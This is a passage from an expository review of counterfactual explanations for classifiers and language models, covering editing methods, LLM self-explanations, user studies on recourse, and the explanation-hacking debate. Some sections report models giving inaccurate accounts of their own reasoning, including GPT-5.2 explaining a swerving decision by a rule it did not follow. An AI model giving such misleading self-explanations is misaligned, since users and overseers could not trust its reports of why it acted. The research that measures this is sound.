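Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews from IMDb, newsgroup posts sorted by topic, and multiple-choice reading tests. The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, then a strong language model. For comparison, the researchers trained editors on texts with randomly placed blanks. Edit size is the number of words added, removed or replaced, as a share of the original text.

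| Task | Decision changed | Edit size | Decision changed, random blanks | Edit size, random blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 100% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | 99.2% | 26.1% | 96.8% | 37.8% |
| Reading tests | 91.5% | 33.1% | 79.9% | 44.0% |

Gradients therefore helped to keep the edits small, but knowing where to edit wasn't enough. When the researchers left the wanted label out of step 2, the average edit to a film review grew from 17.3% to 32.7%.

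Some edits exposed flaws in the classifier. In one review, MiCE changed little more than the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched its decision to "negative" although the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then checked 902 small edits and found that MiCE changed ratings unusually often.

They also deliberately gave a reading-test model a flaw by training it on data in which "It is interesting to note that" often came just before the right answer. MiCE inserted the phrase in 17.2% of its edits. Highlighting words in a passage that didn't contain the phrase could not have revealed this flaw.

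MiCE took about 15 seconds per film review and didn't guarantee the smallest edit. A review may also have several good edits. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, the human edits were about as small as MiCE's (14.9% compared with 17.9%), but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed.

### Trying again instead of aiming better

Large language models can now write the edits without special training, so feature attribution is less necessary. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) prompts such a model for an edit and runs the classifier on the result. If the decision stays the same, it returns the edit to the model with feedback and requests another. It stops as soon as the decision changes, because further polishing sometimes changed it back.

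With the language model Llama 3.3 70B editing the text, two methods that make a single attempt changed the classifier's predicted topic for 42% and 53% of news articles. iFlip changed it for 85% to 98%, depending on the feedback.

One kind of feedback listed the words that an attribution method scored highest. The table shows how often iFlip changed the classifier's decision when the list came from SHAP and the editor was a smaller model, OLMo2-7B. In the last two columns, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the editor may change only the first or only the second.

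| Feedback | Film reviews | News | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Words with the lowest SHAP scores | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% |
| Words with the highest SHAP scores | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |

SHAP's top words were no better overall than random ones. Across all the attribution methods, pointing to the top words instead of the bottom ones raised the success rate by only about 1%, though it reduced the amount of editing by 11%. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models often rephrase whole sentences regardless of the list. Repetition mattered far more, since a method that made one attempt with the same editor succeeded on 31% of news articles, compared with 74% for repeated attempts without feedback.

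### Asking a model to edit its own input

If a large language model made the decision, a user can ask it what would have changed its answer. For example, a doctor might ask why a model predicted a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135. The model might reply that it would have predicted low risk at 110. This is a self-written counterfactual, and it's valid if the model predicts low risk when the doctor submits the altered description in a new conversation.

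*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each description contained two to four facts, which allowed 1,600 to 1,936 combinations per task. The researchers asked every model about every combination, so they knew where its decision boundary lay and the smallest edit that would change its answer.

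When asked simply for a counterfactual, o3 always made valid edits, but they were far too large. Only around 40% of its edits were valid when it was asked for the smallest possible one. In the table, "overshoot" is how much farther the valid edits went than necessary, as a share of the greatest distance between any two descriptions. "Exact" is how often o3 found the smallest edit.

| Task | Any edit: overshoot | Any edit: exact | Smallest edit: overshoot | Smallest edit: exact |
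|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 4.3% | 2% | 26.2% |
| House price | 42% | 0% | 1% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 0% | 2% | 17.5% |

In the house price task, 46% of o3's unrestricted edits that aimed for a price above $1.5 million described the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. A seller would learn almost nothing from such an edit about what it would take to change the model's prediction. Edits that are too small can do more harm, because a patient might reach the suggested blood pressure and still get the same prediction.

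The other models had the same problem. Across all seven, the average share of valid edits in the income task fell from 97% to 36% when the researchers asked for the smallest edit. No model found the smallest edit more than 32% of the time on any task.

In a separate test, o3 always picked the nearest of four descriptions, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its failures. When the researchers reworded the income question for Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, 91.4% of its invalid edits failed under every wording, so an unstable decision boundary doesn't explain the failures either, at least for that model.

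The researchers also read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. None contained an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer to the edited description. Telling the model to make such predictions raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

### Longer texts and other models

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with up to 70 billion parameters. On short film reviews, 42% to 99% of the edits were valid. On school maths problems, where the edit had to produce a particular new answer, 0% to 13% were valid. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to change a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

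A user who checks an edit in the same chat may miss such failures, because the original request, which contains the intended answer, is still in the model's context. With Mistral Small 24B, none of the edited maths problems led to the intended answer in a fresh conversation, but 86% did when the original request remained in context.

Larger models are much more likely to rewrite a text in a way that changes their own decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. On the reviews, the smallest Llama's rewrites changed its own decision in 4% of cases and the largest's in 89%, averaged over three ways of asking. Across both tasks, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

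They also asked the models to first list the words behind their decision, much like writing their own attribution, and then change only those words. The resulting edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but they didn't reliably change more decisions. On film reviews, the share of edits that changed the decision rose from 80% to 94% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 94% to 83% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Because nobody can list every possible film review, these tests measured how close an edit was to the original, not whether a smaller one would have worked.

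*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations, rather than edits, from 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models predicted how each one would answer a similar question, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models mispredicted the model's answer.

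In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

### Finding the edit by experiment

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses. A second model then proposes edits to the prompt, usually 5 to 15. CHIVE runs the first model repeatedly on each edited prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs, so it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. One investigation costs about $1 to $2.

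For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. The code multiplied by its first input and added its second, although it named them "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the code produces numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this error in 1 of 30 responses.

Highlighting "max" and "min" would have correctly marked the source of the error, but a programmer might then have tried "upper" and "lower", which caused the same error. "Multiplier" and "offset" worked, and the experiments showed which kinds of names to avoid.

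Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of their own behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its answers than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as it predicted its own. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in free text, with mixed results. Confident, specific counterfactuals that were wrong sometimes misled the capable models that read them.

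### Checking an edit

Users can test an edit, whether it came from the model, from MiCE or from a friend, by submitting the edited text in a new conversation and looking at the answer. Many chatbots give varying answers to the same text, so one success may be luck. Five successes in a row are stronger evidence, because an edit that works only half the time would produce them only about 3% of the time.

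A user can also test whether an edit is larger than necessary by undoing parts of it. An edit with four separate changes has 14 smaller versions that keep some but not all of the changes, and a patient user could try them all. An edit with 30 changes has more than a billion such versions, which is too many to try by hand.

Even a small, valid edit may be useless to the writer. In one newsgroup post, MiCE replaced a baseball game with "Christian immersion", which changed the post's topic to one the writer didn't want to discuss. Writers can control their wording, but they usually need to keep the facts. The programmer could rename the inputs without changing what the code did. The doctor could type 110 instead of 135 and get a prediction of low risk, but the patient's blood pressure would still be 135.

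## What people achieve with each kind of explanation

Most of the experiments described so far scored explanations by calculation or with simulated users. Tests with people are less common. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a survey of over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, which found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users.

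In some user studies, participants predict what a model will do. In others, they try to change its output or choose the explanation they prefer. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, people might like counterfactuals that don't help them get loans.

### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model sorted excerpts from film reviews into positive and negative. Another used a table of facts about people to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. There were two tests:

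- Students studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again.
- Students saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

LIME showed the students five features and their weights. Another method showed them a counterfactual and the edits that led to it, one at a time, with the model's score after each edit. The table shows how much each method changed the students' accuracy over both tests, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

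| | Film reviews | Income table |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Change with counterfactual paths | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |

LIME clearly helped students on the income table, but neither LIME nor the counterfactual paths clearly helped on the reviews. The margins of error are wide because there were so few students. On the income table, the counterfactual paths might have done anything from lowering accuracy by 5 points to raising it by 15.

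One review excerpt shows why both methods could fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing three words, such as "bittersweet" with "teary", changed the rating to negative. LIME had given those three words tiny weights, so students had no reason to expect the change. The counterfactual path had used different words, such as "sappy", to reach a negative rating, and students couldn't easily tell whether the two sets of edits had anything in common. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

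Counterfactuals can be easier to use if they give ranges. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 people mock loan refusals from a model with four features. Some participants saw a single set of values that would get the loan, such as an income of $1,000. Others saw ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500, and any combination of values within them would get the loan. Participants who saw ranges answered more questions about the model correctly and were more confident in their answers. Whether the explanation used numbers, sentences or a graphic made no significant difference to participants' understanding.

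A guaranteed range also removes doubt about an erratic model's decision for incomes just above the suggested one. VanNostrand and colleagues tested whether people understood such advice but did not test whether they could follow it.

### Judging a model from pictures

The user study of StylEx tested whether people could recognise a changed attribute, but not whether they could use that knowledge. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, gave participants the practical task of working out which of two programs was faulty. Both programs played Space Invaders, a video game in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens. One couldn't see its own ship, but their scores were almost equal.

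The 60 participants first watched a video of each program. They then looked at 20 pictures from the games, each next to a counterfactual picture in which the program would have made a different move. A third picture highlighted the differences. For half of the participants, a generative model drew the counterfactuals. For the others, a search through 25 million real pictures from the game picked the most similar ones with a different move.

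| | Generated pictures | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty program after the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Found it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also identified the fault | 60% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the real pictures clearly didn't help much. They were perfectly plausible, but many differed from the original in too many ways, such as showing extra aliens or a restarted game. The generated pictures had small flaws but differed less from the original. Participants also relied heavily on the highlights, so it may work best to show a map of what changed together with a picture of the result.

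The experiment didn't compare counterfactuals with saliency maps, but *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) compares traditional attribution methods with an animation that gradually changes the X-ray into its counterfactual. Two radiologists rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that each of 240 predictions was correct. When the model had correctly detected a problem, their confidence was 0.15 points higher with the animation. When it had raised a false alarm, the increase was 0.04 points, which could be due to chance. The benefit is small, and two radiologists are too few to show how others would respond. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find their counterfactual scans useful.

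Neither study asked participants to change a model's output. Engineers who test a game-playing program or a medical classifier may only need to judge it, but the seller whose product photograph was rejected needs to take a better one.

### Editing a text until the output changes

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues measured how well people could predict a model's answer and how well they could change it. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's answer for each review, then had three minutes to edit the review until the answer switched. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they couldn't make up a claim that the staff were unfriendly. The model's confidence updated as they typed.

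Some participants saw highlights based on an attribution. After every two reviews with highlights, they saw one without, which tested what they had learned. The table shows the results for a linear model, where the highlights reflected the model's true weights.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed the model's answer correctly | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Switched the answer during training, when one group saw highlights | 8.2% | 36.7% |
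| Switched the answer on the test reviews | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Average fall in the model's confidence on the test reviews | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The weights helped people change the output but not predict it. This makes sense because a person who knows a few influential words can use them in an edit without knowing how all the words in a review combine. Everyone could test as many edits on the model as they had time for, but the first column shows that few people found one that worked without weights to guide their choice of words.

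The second model was BERT, a neural language model. Highlights from LIME and integrated gradients didn't help people lower its confidence on the test reviews. The researchers also trained a linear model to imitate BERT on the whole collection of reviews, and this did help. The linear model gave each word one weight for all reviews, and participants also saw a list of the words with the largest weights. LIME's weights apply near a single review, so they may not be useful for the next one. A general list can also suggest words to add.

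This is direct evidence that popular local explanations may not help people change a model's output. But the test reviews had no highlights, so the result concerns what people learned from earlier explanations, whereas a refused applicant can consult the refusal letter while acting on it.

### Planning a second application

Upadhyay and colleagues studied a task closer to recourse. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had refused an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. The counsellors could choose up to four courses over three semesters, but most skills weren't available every semester. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student might be evicted while waiting.

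The refusal letter gave either a counterfactual (a set of ratings that would have got the internship) or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The algorithm had no information about the timetable. Some timetables let a student follow the advice and reapply after two semesters, but with others this took three semesters, even though a different plan took only two.

Three experiments compared lists with other explanations, and every participant used both. In each cell below, the first number is for the explanation on the left and the second is for the list. Numbers in brackets are effect sizes, where 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

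| Compared with a list | Students accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (100 participants) | 78.5%, 77.2% (0.06) | 2.00, 2.08 (0.38) | 2.90, 2.47 (0.61) |
| Attribution (100 participants) | 81.0%, 79.2% (0.13) | 2.09, 2.06 (0.08) | 2.62, 2.52 (0.27) |
| Two counterfactuals (102 participants) | 88.1%, 72.3% (0.51) | 2.00, 2.01 (0.10) | 2.95, 2.36 (0.75) |

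No more students were accepted with a single counterfactual than with a list. Among accepted students, who all took two or three semesters, those given a single counterfactual were slightly faster when the timetable fitted the advice and much slower when it didn't. In the slower case they averaged 2.90 semesters, so about 10% of them were ready after two semesters, compared with about 53% of those given the list.

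The attribution showed each skill's importance as a bar. The bars didn't significantly raise acceptance, and they made plans slightly slower when the timetable conflicted. Some participants saw that one skill was far more important than the others and put more courses into it, even though it wasn't available in the first semester.

Two counterfactuals raised acceptance substantially but didn't solve the timetable problem. In the conflicting case, both suggested plans took three semesters. The third experiment also included timetables that fitted only one of the two plans. In those cases, students were accepted sooner with two counterfactuals than with a list (2.13 semesters compared with 2.34, effect size 0.44), so a second option helps if it happens to suit the person.

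### Why a list could work better

Most participants copied the counterfactual, even when it meant a late application. Participants who had a list more often weighed the skills against the timetable. If the top skill wasn't available in time, they moved on to the next one.

This could work because of how the algorithm weighted the skills. One extra star in the most important skill added 0.8 to the score, and one in each of the others added 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose a counterfactual recommends three more stars in the top skill, which adds 2.4. Two more stars in each of the top two skills would add 2.6, so that would work too. A counsellor couldn't know this from the counterfactual alone, but might guess it from the ranking.

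The guess could also be wrong. With conflicting timetables in the first experiment, 23% of the plans based on lists failed, and nearly half of the successful ones took three semesters. Participants earned a bonus of five cents for success in two semesters, one cent for success in three and nothing for failure, so a faster plan was worth trying if it had more than a one in five chance of success. A real applicant might reasonably prefer a slower plan that is certain to work.

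The lists in this study were also more useful than most refusal letters because they ranked skills by the model's weights, which show where an extra star helps most. Lenders typically use SHAP or LIME scores instead, which can rank the features differently, as they did for the applicant in the first section. The bars in the second experiment also showed weights, so that experiment didn't test how people use SHAP values.

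In addition, students could improve every skill, more stars were always better, and each course had a known effect. Many features in a credit model have none of these properties, and Cheon and colleagues found that letters based on SHAP often contained no feature that could change the decision by itself. The experiments therefore don't show that a typical refusal letter works as well as a counterfactual.

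Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they used an invented dataset and a simple model, and that their participants hadn't been refused themselves. They argue that the study still proves that counterfactuals can fail, and that in real life an algorithm would lack information about even more of a person's circumstances. Their conclusion is fair for counterfactuals that leave out those circumstances, but if the students could have entered their timetable, a search with constraints like those of Ustun and colleagues could have looked for a plan that took two semesters. Budde and colleagues cite a study in which people benefited more from ruling out changes or setting limits on them than from ranking features by priority.

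### What people prefer

Lists were the least popular explanation in all three of Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments. When the alternative was a list, 74% of participants preferred one counterfactual, 76% preferred an attribution, and 75% preferred two counterfactuals. People who chose counterfactuals liked having exact numbers, which made it easier to select courses. Some who chose lists said they felt freer to make their own plan. Lists also got students accepted soonest when the timetable conflicted, so choosing explanations by popularity would have ruled out the fastest one in that case.

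Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The ratings didn't predict whether the students would then answer correctly. VanNostrand and colleagues, however, found that people who felt they understood the loan model answered more questions correctly. How people feel about an explanation may therefore predict their performance better in some tasks than in others.

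People don't always prefer counterfactuals. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan experiment in which people understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. Budde and colleagues summarise other studies in which people generally saw counterfactuals as more actionable, especially after a refusal, but a counterfactual that didn't suit the user could be worse than a list of important features.

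People also differ in what they consider an easy change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a two-day study in which 41 participants faced realistic credit applications. The results supported measuring the difficulty of a change separately for each person instead of using one standard distance measure for everyone.

Asking people about their preferences also has a drawback. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared two interfaces for a fictional loan. One asked users about their preferences and guided them to a plan. The other showed several plans and let users change the values themselves. Users tended to find the guided version more efficient, but felt less free to explore the effects of other changes.

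### Whether recourse should come first

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argued in 2020 that recourse is valuable because people need to know how to reverse decisions to plan their lives. For example, a couple who hope to buy a house in three years need to know now whether paying off a debt would get them a mortgage. Some philosophers, however, doubt that recourse should be the main aim of explanations.

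Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, reply that explanations should first help people understand a decision. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. "If you were five to ten years younger, you would have got the loan" gives the main reason, but the applicant can't act on it. "If you had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more" tells the applicant what to change but hides the role of age.

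They argue that recourse can shift responsibility from the institution to the person. They compare this to a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the landlord used illegal building materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next home, but it would distract them from their claim against the landlord.

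Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that recourse relies on assumptions about people's lives. Advice to cut non-essential spending, for instance, might include cutting donations to a church. Because a search can produce thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, a company can choose one that hides bias. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a publishable result.

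The argument about responsibility is strong when the model may be unfair, because an applicant who hears only about debt won't think to challenge the use of age. It is weaker when the decision was reasonable, since an applicant who learns only the main reason may never find out that a smaller debt would have been enough. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer, correctly, that knowing which options are closed also helps people plan, but it doesn't tell them which options are open.

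Explanation hacking is a problem for attributions too, although Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe it as apparently unique to counterfactuals. As the bank example showed, a lender that can choose its comparison group can change the order of the reasons in a refusal letter. Putting understanding first therefore doesn't stop the lender from choosing a convenient explanation.

The bank could give the 65-year-old both explanations. Which one takes priority matters more when there is room for only one, or when developers must decide what their software should search for. The internship experiments also suggest that the two aims can support each other, since counsellors who knew which skills mattered could adapt their plans. That worked because the students could improve those skills, which isn't possible with age.

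Upadhyay and colleagues also ask why applicants should have to depend on explanations at all. Institutions keep their models secret to protect their intellectual property and stop people from gaming the models. If the counsellors had been able to run the algorithm themselves, they could have tested every course plan and chosen the fastest one that worked.
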